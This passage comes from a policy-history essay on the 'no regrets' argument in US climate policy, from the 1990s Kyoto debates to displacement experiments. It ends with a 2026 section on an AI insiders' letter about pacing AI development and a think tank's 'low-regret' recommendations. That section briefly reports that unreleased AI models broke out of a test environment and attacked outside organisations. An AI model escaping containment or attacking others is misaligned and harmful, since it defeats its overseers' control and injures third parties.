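The Reason Foundation also argued that the only rationale for direct and aggressive cuts would be "clear indications" that temperatures were rising and would cause massive economic, environmental and political upheavals. This is the ceiling reading with an exception that is very hard to meet. Rising temperatures could be measured, but the upheavals could only be forecast, and the foundation's complaint was that forecasts were unreliable. A measure that prevented moderate damage at a small cost would never qualify, however certain the damage became.

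The foundation argued against "aggressive" reductions and did not address the measures between those and the free ones. Reason's *Keep Your Cool* (1990), an article in the magazine the foundation publishes, also skips these intermediate measures. It cites two scientists at the Woods Hole Research Center, Richard Houghton and George Woodwell, who had called for the world to halve its fossil fuel use, stop deforestation and replant on a massive scale. The article agrees that ending the build-up of carbon dioxide would take cuts of that size, and predicts that they would cause a worldwide economic collapse far worse than the Great Depression.

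That may be a good argument against quickly halving the use of fossil fuels, but it doesn't apply to a tax of $5 per ton of carbon, or to the farming and forestry measures that the National Academy of Sciences panel priced at a few dollars a ton. Free measures are easily the better choice if the only alternative is economic collapse. Opponents had some reason to focus on the large steps, because the IPCC's scientists agreed that holding carbon dioxide steady would take very deep cuts. Someone who expected each small step to lead to a larger one might sensibly object to the first, but that expectation is a prediction about politics and needs its own evidence.

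### Doing nothing, or removing subsidies

Some opponents thought the government was more likely to regret acting than not acting. Two days after Bush addressed the IPCC in February 1990, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a short paper by its analyst Kent Jeffreys supporting the president's research-first approach. Jeffreys did not use the phrase "no regrets". He wrote that in two years, predictions of warming by the mid-21st century had fallen from an average of 9 degrees Fahrenheit to 3 or 4, and predictions of sea-level rise had fallen from three feet to one. If a government had acted on the earlier figures, it would have adopted costly policies for a crisis that was only half as serious.

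This was the most interesting argument in the paper, but it proves less than Jeffreys thought. It shows that estimates can be too high, but gives no reason to expect the next revision to lower them again, since a forecaster who expected that should already have lowered the estimate. His evidence that there might be no warming was weaker. He cited the number of winters in which arctic air had reached the south-eastern United States, and a study that found no significant trend in temperatures across the contiguous states, which cover less than 2 per cent of the Earth's surface.

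The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a more thorough rejection of the science by Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at MIT. He saw "no substantive basis" for predicting sizeable warming from the observed increases in carbon dioxide, methane and CFCs. If he was right, the expected climate benefit of any measure was close to zero, so the ordinary cost-benefit test and the no-regrets test would give the same answers. The ceiling rule, which excludes measures with a net cost, makes a difference only for people who concede that there may be a danger. That may be why it appealed most to those who called the science uncertain rather than wrong.

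The Competitive Enterprise Institute went furthest in redefining the phrase when it proposed in 2000 to repeal government interventions that held back cleaner technology. This was a no-regrets policy by the ordinary definition, as long as each repeal was worth making anyway. The idea of ending subsidies had mainstream support. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* on the economics of climate change, from its 1995 assessment, cited several studies which found that phasing out fuel subsidies could cut the world's emissions by 4 to 18 per cent while raising real incomes. The IPCC's economists warned that governments often keep subsidies for social reasons and may find them hard to remove.

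But appliance standards and building codes are interventions too, and the National Academy of Sciences panel had recommended them as ways to achieve savings at no net cost. A government that repealed them along with the fuel subsidies could lose part of what it gained by ending the subsidies.

### The IPCC's judgement in 1995

The IPCC used the same definition of no-regrets measures as the test B ≥ C, and gave "measures worth doing anyway" as another name for them. Its economists found significant opportunities of this kind in most countries. They also found three rationales in the literature for going further:

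- **Aggregate net damage.** Climate change would probably do more harm than good overall, so avoiding some of it has a value. This is the term E in the ordinary test.
- **Risk aversion.** People will pay more than their expected loss to avoid a large one. A homeowner with a 1 in 100 chance of losing a $200,000 house expects to lose $2,000 on average, but may gladly pay $2,500 for insurance.
- **The precautionary principle.** The 1992 climate treaty already contained a version of it.

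This was a judgement about what the research supported. The IPCC described its report as an assessment, not a prescription, and set no target. It listed published estimates of the damage done by each additional tonne of carbon, from $5 to $125, and declined to endorse any. The lowest, which matched the starting tax in Nordhaus's model, would justify only the cheapest measures beyond the free ones. The highest, about $34 per tonne of carbon dioxide, would add the farming and forestry measures in the National Academy of Sciences table but not cleaner electricity, at $45. Both estimates supported going beyond no-regrets measures, but a careful opponent could have argued that neither justified going very far.

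Despite large differences of opinion, the IPCC's economists agreed that energy efficiency could improve by perhaps 10 to 30 per cent above the expected trend within two or three decades, at zero or negative net cost. Emissions could still rise despite these gains. If a country's emissions would otherwise grow by 14.3 per cent a decade, as America's did in the 1990s, they would be about 40 per cent higher after 25 years. If the country used 10 per cent less energy than expected, and its emissions fell in proportion, they would still be about 26 per cent above where they started. Only savings near the top of the IPCC's range would bring emissions back to their original level, with a 30 per cent reduction in energy use putting them about 2 per cent below it.

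Some engineering studies estimated that developed countries could cut emissions by 20 per cent within two or three decades at no cost or at a net saving. Most whole-economy models put the yearly effect of holding emissions at their 1990 level between a gain of 0.5 per cent of national output and a loss of 2 per cent. The IPCC traced much of the gap to the assumptions about energy markets that had divided engineers and economists in 1991. Its list of policies that could achieve the free savings included efficiency standards and incentives as well as information programmes and the removal of subsidies. An opponent who ruled out standards therefore also ruled out some no-regrets measures.

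The IPCC's economists expected the savings from no-regrets policies to cover at least part of the cost of a fuller programme, which is a strong version of the floor reading. The National Academy of Sciences panel's figures imply the same, since the possible savings of $81 billion a year were more than twenty times the cost of all the next-cheapest measures. The IPCC gave opponents some support on the cost of delay, reporting no consensus in the literature. Some studies found that delay cost little and others that it could be expensive.

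### How opponents answered

Opponents could have used that disagreement about delay. Singer instead attacked the IPCC's authority, in a *Wall Street Journal* article that Senator Chuck Hagel had printed in the Congressional Record in July 1997. Singer argued that most of the 2,100 or so contributors and reviewers of the IPCC's reports were social scientists, policy experts and government officials rather than climate experts, and that satellites had recorded no warming in twenty years. His complaint about expertise is a reasonable objection to citing the number of contributors as evidence about atmospheric physics. But it does not answer the judgement about no-regrets measures, which was a matter for economists and which Singer's article did not discuss.

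Senator Frank Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, gave a better answer. He cited a Stanford Energy Modeling Forum analysis in which a long-term strategy achieved the same reduction in emissions as a quick one at one-fifth of the cost, because companies could replace their equipment as it wore out. The IPCC's economists agreed that scrapping equipment early was expensive, but they also concluded that governments should adopt policies as soon as possible, so that companies would choose efficient equipment when they replaced the old. Murkowski opposed carbon taxes and strict regulation, which are the usual ways to influence that choice.

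Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona quoted Robert Balling of Arizona State University, who claimed that realistic policies would have little effect on the climate and that delaying them would do little harm. If that argument were right, it would apply to a small carbon tax as much as to a treaty.

### The Byrd–Hagel resolution

In 1995, governments meeting in Berlin agreed to negotiate new emissions commitments for developed countries but not for developing ones. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, wanted to change those terms before the Kyoto conference in December 1997. On 25 July 1997, the Senate approved their resolution by 95 votes to 0, with five senators not voting (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997).

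The resolution stated that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that required new limits or reductions from developed countries, unless it also required "new specific scheduled commitments" from developing countries within the same compliance period. It also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (1997) told its newsletter readers that the Senate would not ratify a treaty of either kind. The resolution only advised the president and did not bind the Senate, but this made little difference in practice because a treaty needs a two-thirds majority there.

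The condition about harm was looser than the ceiling rule because it allowed a treaty to cost more than its other benefits were worth, as long as it did not cause serious harm. That left room for some insurance against warming. Neither test included the damage a treaty would prevent, so senators could apply the condition without deciding how dangerous warming was, which helped them agree.

Hagel and Byrd disagreed about the danger. Hagel told the Senate that scientists had not come close to establishing that there was a problem. Byrd believed that human activity was probably warming the planet and that this justified "taking some action and taking it now". John Kerry of Massachusetts, who voted for the resolution, said that some of its cosponsors wanted no treaty at all. James Inhofe of Oklahoma confirmed this by saying he would oppose the treaty whatever happened. As in the Senate's approval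 of the 1992 climate treaty, the large majority included senators with opposite aims.

Byrd and several colleagues used the debate to soften the first condition. Byrd said developing countries would need binding commitments suited to their level of industry, but not the same limits as the United States. Kyl disliked this flexibility because a developing country could satisfy the timetable with a target so lax that it had no effect.

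### Cost and the developing countries

Evidence supported both objections, though some of it was poor. Estimates of job losses from a treaty ranged from 250,000, in an article by the Republican politician Jack Kemp, to between 1.25 and 1.5 million, from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions. The administration had abandoned its own economic model the previous week and had no figure to offer in reply. According to Senator Pat Roberts of Kansas, Janet Yellen, who chaired Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, had testified that returning emissions to their 1990 level would require a tax of $100 per ton of carbon. That is near the top of the IPCC's range of $5 to $125 for the damage a ton does, so the ordinary test would support the tax only if the damage was close to the highest estimates.

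There was also a precedent for discounting such forecasts. Max Baucus, a Montana Democrat, reported that trading sulphur dioxide permits under the 1990 Clean Air Act had cut pollution for less than one-tenth of the cost industry had predicted. Several senators wanted the same kind of trading in a climate treaty, but Hagel opposed it in any form.

On developing countries, Hagel cited a draft report for the Energy Department that concluded that limits on six energy-intensive industries would mainly move output, jobs and emissions to countries outside the agreement. Those industries are the most likely to move, so the result would overstate the effect on the whole economy. The IPCC's economists accepted that this shift could happen but found the estimates too varied to guide policy. A simpler and stronger argument for including developing countries was that their total emissions would overtake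 those of developed countries within a few decades, and no treaty could control the climate for long without them.

This objection appealed to people who agreed about little else. Unions feared job losses, sceptics disliked any treaty, and senators who accepted the science wanted an effective one. The Climate Investigations Center's *Global Climate Information Project ClimateFacts.org 1997 TV Ads*, a page on the advertising campaign against the treaty, lists the United Mine Workers alongside the Global Climate Coalition and the US Chamber of Commerce.

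### Voluntary measures in the debate

Senators did discuss voluntary measures, and by 1997 they could judge the results. According to figures that senators quoted, the country was about to miss its emissions goal for 2000 by 10 to 13 per cent. Baucus concluded that voluntary action had not worked and that the new treaty needed binding limits. John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, praised company projects such as the Southern Company's planting of 20 million trees, but he thought only legally binding measures would produce the new technology the problem required. Barbara Mikulski, a Maryland Democrat, listed the voluntary programmes in Clinton's plan as important steps the country had already taken, and opposed any treaty that would send jobs abroad.

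Roberts and Kyl wanted to keep the voluntary approach. Roberts thought it had made sense because the science was unclear. Kyl objected to replacing voluntary goals with binding ones and wanted to wait for the science to develop. Their position was close to the Bush administration's, but neither claimed that the voluntary measures had succeeded. Mitch McConnell came closest to defending the results, saying that the cheap fuel and strong economy behind the missed goal were nothing to apologise for.

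Supporters of a treaty used the insurance argument. Kerry quoted the National Academy of Sciences panel's conclusion that insurance was cheap. Senator Bob Kerrey, a Nebraska Democrat, quoted William Nordhaus, the economist whose model had ranked stabilising emissions as worse than doing nothing. Nordhaus still rejected inaction, because "uncertainty alone cannot justify waiting". Opponents who cited his work against targets could not fairly cite it in favour of the ceiling.

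The no-regrets argument was therefore a minor part of the case against Kyoto. Neither of the resolution's conditions depended on it, and the complaint about developing countries would have applied whatever no-regrets measures the United States had taken. The phrase had been more useful to opponents earlier in the decade, when they needed an alternative to an emissions target. By 1997 they had a reason to refuse a particular treaty and no longer needed to offer an alternative.

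Some opponents had also stopped regarding modest measures as safe. Mike Enzi, a Republican from Wyoming, the country's largest coal-producing state, described the voluntary treaty of 1992 as "the nose of the camel" and the binding one as the rest of the animal, now inside the tent. He thought a small commitment was dangerous because it would lead to a larger one.

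## After 1997: Did small measures displace larger ones?

Enzi feared that a small climate commitment would lead to a large one, while many environmentalists feared that a small measure would let a government avoid a large one. The American record since Kyoto offers some evidence on both fears, and researchers have also tested the environmentalists' fear in experiments.

### The 2002 goal

Clinton never sent the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate, and George W. Bush withdrew from it after taking office in 2001, as the National Security Archive recounts. On 14 February 2002 Bush announced a replacement, a goal for greenhouse-gas intensity, meaning emissions per dollar of national output. The White House's *US Global Climate Change Policy* (2002) called for an 18 per cent cut in intensity over ten years, from 183 to 151 metric tons per million dollars. The government would ask industries for voluntary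 agreements and offer $4.6 billion in tax incentives over five years for things like renewable energy and hybrid cars.

A fall in intensity reduces emissions only if the economy grows slowly enough. On these figures, emissions would have stayed level if output had grown by about 21 per cent over the decade, or just under 2 per cent a year. With growth of 3 per cent a year, they would have risen by about 11 per cent.

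The plan promised additional measures, possibly including a broad market-based programme, if the country was off track in 2012 and "sound science justifies further policy action". This was closer to a trigger than anything in the 1992 or 1993 plans, but both conditions had to hold. Officials expected most of the improvement to happen without any new policy, so the country could easily meet the goal, and the government would then have had no duty to do more, however alarming the science had become. Intensity fell by more than 18 per cent, helped by a deep recession and by power companies switching from coal to cheap natural gas, so the promise never took effect.

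Bush also asked his energy secretary for a way to give companies transferable credits for emissions cuts they registered early. Such credits would be worth little unless a later government limited emissions, so companies holding them would have had a reason to want a limit. Companies that joined Green Lights had no such reason, because their reward was lower electricity bills.

Congress came closest to a national limit in June 2009, when the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits. The Senate never voted on the bill.

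### Leaving the climate convention

Barack Obama took the country into the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which each government chooses its own pledge, much as Japan had proposed in 1991. He did not ask the Senate to approve it, and he and later Joe Biden relied on the 1992 treaty, which the Senate had already approved, according to the Associated Press' *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). Biden promised to cut emissions by 61 to 66 per cent by 2035. Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in both his terms, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

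Three weeks before that date, on 7 January, Trump announced that the United States would also leave the 1992 convention, the IPCC and 64 other international bodies. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called such institutions wasteful, captured by hostile interests, or a threat to American sovereignty.

The announcement did not immediately end American membership, because a country has to notify the United Nations and then wait a year. The UN recorded the American notice as taking effect on 27 February 2026, according to a Competitive Enterprise Institute statement quoted by Bradley in *Trump Takes U.S. Out of United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. In mid-November 2026 the exit was still due on 27 February 2027 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026), so the United States was legally still a member. But it had already stopped paying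 for the convention, had filed no emissions data in 2025 and had sent no delegates to that year's conference in Brazil (OKDiario, *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*).

Legal experts are unsure whether a president acting alone can withdraw from the convention, according to Swissinfo's *Five ways Trump’s climate rollback could affect the world*. The Constitution requires the Senate's consent to make a treaty but has no rule for ending one. Supporters of the withdrawal cite *Goldwater v. Carter*, a 1979 case in which the Supreme Court declined to review President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. In *America's Irreversible Goodbye to Climate Governance*, Shanahan reposted an article from the CO2 Coalition, a group opposed to climate regulation, which concludes that opponents have no clear way to stop the withdrawal in court. That may prove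 right, but the Court did not settle in 1979 whether a president can end a treaty alone. Only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a later president would have to rejoin the convention before rejoining the agreement.

Enzi's fear was partly justified. A treaty without binding limits led to something more ambitious, without another Senate vote. That also gave opponents a reason to remove the treaty itself.

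### Why the United States adopted no binding limit

The no-regrets argument is only one candidate for why the country never adopted a binding national limit. Each explanation should have left different traces.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Governments accept cheap limits and refuse expensive ones | Bush accepted an expensive acid-rain law in 1990 and refused a climate target in 1992 that looked cheap to meet |
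| The Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties | Treaties fail, but domestic limits pass | The 1993 energy tax and the 2009 cap, which did not need two-thirds, also failed in the Senate |
| Industry lobbying | Opposition is strongest where coal and oil matter most, and opponents change their reasons more readily than their conclusion | Coal-state senators led the opposition, and the main argument changed from no-regrets measures to developing countries |
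| The exemption of developing countries | Opposition falls once all countries take part | The United States left the Paris Agreement twice, though nearly every country had joined |
| The no-regrets argument | Support for limits falls when cheap measures are available, and recovers when people stop using the argument | Officials opposed the Toronto target before Bush took office, and the Senate voted 95 to 0 after the argument had faded |

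Cost explains the lack of larger measures more than any other factor does. It was the main concern of the officials who decided policy in 1991 and of most senators in 1997. But the first Bush administration refused even a target that looked cheap, because it feared being bound if its forecast was wrong. That concern was more about risk than expected cost.

The Senate's rules mattered much more after 1993 than during the Bush years, when the majority leader, George Mitchell, was pressing the administration to do more. Lobbying is the hardest cause to isolate, because a senator from West Virginia had reasons to protect coal whether or not coal companies lobbied.

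A comparison with Europe is evidence that the no-regrets argument did not play a large role of its own. European analysts also believed that large savings were available at no net cost, but their ministers took this as a sign that a target would be cheap to meet. The same belief was used to justify adopting a target in Germany and refusing one in the United States, which suggests that governments drew the conclusion they already preferred.

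The no-regrets argument probably made refusal easier. Bush changed his position on treaty talks twice in 1989 after other governments and members of Congress criticised him, so embarrassment affected him somewhat, and a list of measures already under way reduced it. Without the list he might have accepted a target date or emissions level in 1992, but the British compromise on the word "aim" owed more to his threat to stay away from Rio than to the list. On this evidence, the argument mostly gave officials a way to describe and defend a decision they had reached for other reasons.

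### The ozone treaties

The ozone treaties show that a weak first agreement need not be the last, because governments followed the 1985 Vienna Convention with binding limits at Montreal in 1987. American officials copied the Vienna design for climate, so the design cannot be what held the climate treaty back. The climate convention also led to binding limits, at Kyoto, but it took five years instead of two, and this time the United States refused to accept them.

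CFCs were a much easier problem. A few chemical companies made them, and substitutes looked feasible. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the expected harm included skin cancer among Americans. DuPont, the largest producer, came out in support of international limits in 1986. Nothing similar happened with coal and oil, which supplied most of the country's energy and employed people in many states.

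The comparison also weakens the argument about developing countries. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and the Senate still approved it by 83 votes to 0 in 1988. A supporter of the Byrd–Hagel resolution could reply that those countries had accepted a schedule, though a later one, and that the protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. That rule, which Kyoto lacked, directly addressed the worry that production would move abroad.

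An earlier episode looks more like displacement. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most aerosol sprays. Public interest then faded, and a 1980 EPA proposal to limit other uses was never adopted. Ronald Reagan's election explains this at least as well as the aerosol ban does. Either way, the pause ended within a few years, once the evidence of damage to the ozone layer became hard to dispute.

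### Experiments that found displacement

The historical record cannot show what officials would have done without the cheap measures. Experiments can compare people who were offered a cheap measure with people who were not, but the participants are usually survey respondents, not officials.

The most direct test is a set of six experiments published in 2019. The researchers asked people to imagine that they were policymakers deciding whether to adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could choose only whether to adopt the tax. Others could also choose a "nudge", a light-touch measure that changes behaviour without forbidding anything. Here, the government would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. This second group could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so choosing the nudge did not rule out the tax.

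| Participants and question | Support for the tax without the nudge | Support with the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people online, same question | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people online, with the tax's effect on prices spelled out | 46% | 38% |
| 402 people online, with prices spelled out again | 45% | 26% |
| 400 people online, with a pension nudge in place of the energy one | 44% | 44% |
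| 321 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

The graduates answered a slightly different question. Those in the left-hand column decided on the tax before hearing about the nudge, while the others decided on the nudge first. Over half of all the graduates surveyed had held jobs that influenced public policy.

Two of the drops, from 72 to 63 per cent and from 46 to 38 per cent, were small enough that each might be due to chance. Across all the environmental experiments, the average effect was about 0.3 standard deviations, or roughly 15 percentage points for a policy that half the public supports.

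The pension nudge is the most useful comparison in the table. It should have reduced support for the carbon tax if people simply disliked adopting two policies at once, but it did not. Support for the tax fell only when the nudge addressed the same problem. The same pattern appeared outside climate policy, where support for expanding Social Security fell from 59 to 41 per cent when people first considered a nudge towards retirement saving. Deciding on the carbon tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

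Participants rated the energy nudge about as effective as the tax, or more so, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In a final experiment, the researchers corrected this misperception. Support for the tax was 60 per cent among people who considered the nudge first, 72 per cent among people who also read that the nudge would have only a small effect, and 73 per cent among people who read that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes. Support for the nudge stayed at around 80 per cent.

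This last result matters most for the no-regrets debate. Telling people that a cheap measure solves only a small part of the problem kept it from displacing support for larger measures, and did not reduce support for the cheap measure itself. Telling them this amounts to giving them the floor reading.

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the Japanese government encouraged households to save electricity. Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford, surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan and asked half of them to mark on a checklist the energy-saving actions they took. Those who got the checklist were about 13 per cent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, according to Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues*. He then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it before, and those who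 ticked the most boxes moved furthest against the tax. A checklist with a single very easy action had no effect, which suggests that people need to feel they have made real progress before they decide they have done enough.

Researchers in New Zealand surveyed 1,846 owners of small rural properties and gave some of them information about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports that this information lowered support for national climate policy, and was more likely to do so than to lower support for policies protecting wildlife. In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues propose that this happens because people and policymakers have limited attention, so focusing on what individuals can do leaves less time for taxes and mandates.

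None of these studies involved voluntary action by companies, which made up much of Clinton's plan. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) gave voters, environmental activists and government officials descriptions of companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. These programmes resembled Green Lights and the utility agreements, and officials are closer to the people who made the decisions in the 1990s than an online sample is.

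### Experiments that did not

Other researchers have looked for displacement and not found it. *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 303 people in Iran and 308 students in Australia each rated ten climate policies. Eight of the ten concerned individual choices, such as lifestyle changes, for one group and government policies for another, while a control group saw an equal mix. In the second, 624 members of the Australian public saw only individual measures, only government measures, or a science quiz. All the measures concerned energy, where displacement seemed most likely.

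Reading about individual measures did not reduce support for government policy in either experiment. Participants saw little conflict between individual measures and government policies, and rated the policies as more effective.

The first experiment was probably too small to settle much. Its sample of about 300, split three ways, would detect an effect as large as the 2019 average only about 60 per cent of the time at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The second would detect it about 85 per cent of the time, so its result carries more weight. But the Australians and Iranians were rating measures, while the Americans were deciding which ones a government should adopt. Reading about eight ways to save energy may not make people feel that anybody has dealt with the problem, so both sets of results may be correct.

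Who pays for the larger policy also matters. In *Moderating spillover* (2021), Sparkman, Attari and Weber found that reflecting on one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy, and only when people read that individuals, not industry, will bear the costs. Ghasemi and colleagues add that the reduction in this study disappeared, and even reversed, when people thought about how their past actions fitted their values. They also cite a 2018 study by Carrico and colleagues, in which people who cut down on red meat for environmental reasons were as likely as others to give to an environmental organisation.

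A wider review by Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021) pooled studies of whether adopting one green behaviour makes people more or less likely to adopt another, and found no consistent effect. It covered behaviours and intentions, though, and a person's willingness to recycle is quite different from their views on a tax.

Displacement therefore seems most likely when people believe that somebody has adopted the small measure, overestimate what it will do, and expect to pay for the larger one themselves. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting small actions as steps towards the larger goal of limiting climate change. Speth did this in 1981 and Baker came close in 1989, but the White House had stopped by April 1990.

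### Early measures that led to stricter ones

Political scientists have found cases in which modest measures built support for stricter ones. *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (Jonas Meckling, Nina Kelsey and colleagues, 2015) argues that government support for renewable energy creates groups of companies, workers and investors who benefit from climate policy and will lobby for more of it. It notes that most places that had put a price on carbon had already adopted subsidies or quotas for renewable power.

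This pattern is suggestive, but it comes from looking back at the places that succeeded. To know whether early measures help, we also need to count the places that adopted them and then stopped, which would include the US federal government. Voters who care about the climate are also more likely to elect governments that adopt both kinds of policy, which would produce the same pattern even if the early policy contributed nothing.

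Michael Pahle, Dallas Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, describe more exactly how an early measure might help. It helps if it removes an obstacle to stricter policy, such as high costs, opposition from those who would lose, weak institutions, or inaction by other countries. They use Germany and California as cases. German payments to producers of solar power helped bring down the price of solar panels, which made later limits cheaper to meet.

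California is the more telling comparison because it is under the same federal constitution. The state began setting efficiency standards for appliances and buildings in the 1970s. Many of those standards paid for themselves, so they were no-regrets measures in the strict sense. In 2006 its legislature passed a law requiring emissions to return to their 1990 level by 2020, the kind of commitment that the federal government had refused. The state's earlier no-regrets measures did not prevent it from adopting a binding limit.

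California's standards were compulsory, and the state had developed an agency with the staff and data to enforce them. This gave it more to build on than a list of voluntary federal agreements that each Congress could shrink. The standards also had little to do with the climate when they began, so nobody was offering them as a substitute for an emissions limit.

The displacement experiments record what people think minutes after they hear about a small measure, while the research on sequencing covers years, such as the time solar companies took to become large enough to influence legislation. A cheap measure could reduce support for a tax this year but increase it ten years later, if in the meantime it creates a group that gains from stricter policy. Insulation and lighting upgrades created few such groups, which may be why the American programmes of the 1990s produced no lobby for a carbon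 limit.

### From surveys to Congress

Members of Congress may be less prone to displacement than survey participants, who decide alone, in a few minutes, with no consequences. Members hear from companies, unions, staff and voters over months and usually know more about what each measure would do, and correct information removed the displacement in the 2019 experiments. But this expectation may not hold, because policy school graduates' support for the tax fell by as much as the public's.

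A more basic difficulty is that the carbon tax already had public support. In the first of the 2019 experiments, 70 per cent of participants supported it when it was the only option, yet Congress has never passed one. A shift of 10 or 15 points in public opinion might decide a referendum, but it would matter less to a senator from a coal-mining state.

If cheap measures did displace a limit on emissions in Washington, they probably did so in ways a survey cannot reproduce, perhaps by taking up a committee's time, giving a president something to announce, or letting a senator vote for climate action without voting for its cost. The most plausible case is from October 1992, when Congress passed the Energy Policy Act and let the stronger Global Climate Protection Act die. Members who had sponsored the stronger bill could tell voters they had acted on climate. But the bill's sponsors were far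 short of a House majority, and Bush, who had just refused the same target in the climate treaty, would probably have vetoed it.

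## 2025–2026: Low-regret proposals for AI

In the summer of 2026, employees of the largest American AI companies asked the US government to prepare for slowing AI development. The Institute for Progress, a science and technology policy think tank in Washington, replied with 23 "low-regret" measures. The reasoning behind them is similar to the "no regrets" case for insulation and efficient lighting.

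### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The letter came out on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and had more than 1,300 by early August. Signers from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, so that AI systems would design and test better ones. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes the letter's key line, that "industry, government, and society at large may need the option to buy time".

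The signers asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes the tools as a way to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary". The signers went to the government because they thought no company could realistically slow down alone.

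OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which also endorsed it. OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

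No coal or oil company did anything comparable in the 1990s. The nearest parallel is DuPont's support for limits on CFCs, but the AI companies endorsed only a request for the means to set limits later. Endorsing it cost them nothing at the time.

### The Institute for Progress's reply

On 6 August, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) published the institute's assessment, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* It divides the letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to pace it is a good response.

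They found the most evidence for the first claim. The length of software task that AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every seven months, and a simple model from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, projected that more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks could be automated by 2032. The institute was cautious in using the seven-month figure, which is the average since 2019. METR's January 2026 figures show a doubling about every three months since 2024.

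It is less clear that automation is speeding up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's tests suggested that progress had sped up with its newest models, but as of August the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration. A shortage of computing power or useful data could keep progress at its current rate even if AI systems did all the research.

The Institute for Progress called the other two claims hard to measure. It took three dangers seriously: attackers might gain new abilities faster than defenders could respond, companies might lose control of their systems, and one company might gain far too much power. There was already some evidence for the danger of losing control. In July, unreleased OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

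The institute was much less sure about pacing than the signers were. It called the term vague and warned that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new medicines. In a two-part version for the blog Noahpinion, Fist and Khan described slowing the frontier as "a drastic step". In the second part, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote that they "aren't certain" the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially if governments regulate badly.

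They also worried that, without preparation, serious harm from AI would lead the public to demand action. Politicians might then adopt a crude measure, such as the ban on AI data centres that some had recently proposed. Participants at the 1991 Harvard climate meeting had feared that a few hot summers could set off the same sequence.

Their answer was a conditional form of pacing. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power into spreading existing AI more widely or into research that makes further automation safer. The institute thought that under such a system AI could still improve much faster than it does now. It did not argue that current automation justified pacing, or that the government should commit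 in advance to any set of rules.

### Five criteria and 23 recommendations

According to the institute, any measure taken now should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. impose low costs, or deliver clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
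4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

The third criterion is the low-regret test itself, which a measure can pass by having clear other benefits or by costing little. The first kind may be no-regrets in the climate sense, but a measure that merely costs little may have no other benefit, in which case it is cheap insurance. The fourth and fifth criteria address harm that policy itself might do, which the climate definition treated only as part of cost.

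The 23 recommendations fall into seven areas.

| Area | Example | Value if automated research proves harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A law requiring companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research | Better public knowledge of other AI risks |
| Government capacity | At least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body | Expertise on AI risks of every kind |
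| Risk management | CAISI guidelines with risk thresholds and "if-then" commitments | Small |
| Verification | A consortium to build tools that show how a data centre uses its chips | Some, if companies use the tools for other safety agreements |
| Resilience | $80 million a year for a federal early-warning system for new pathogens | Large, since natural pandemics occur too |
| The US lead over China | Closing gaps in export controls on AI chips | Depends on one's view of the rivalry with China |
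| International cooperation | Using talks with China to draw up joint guidelines | Small |

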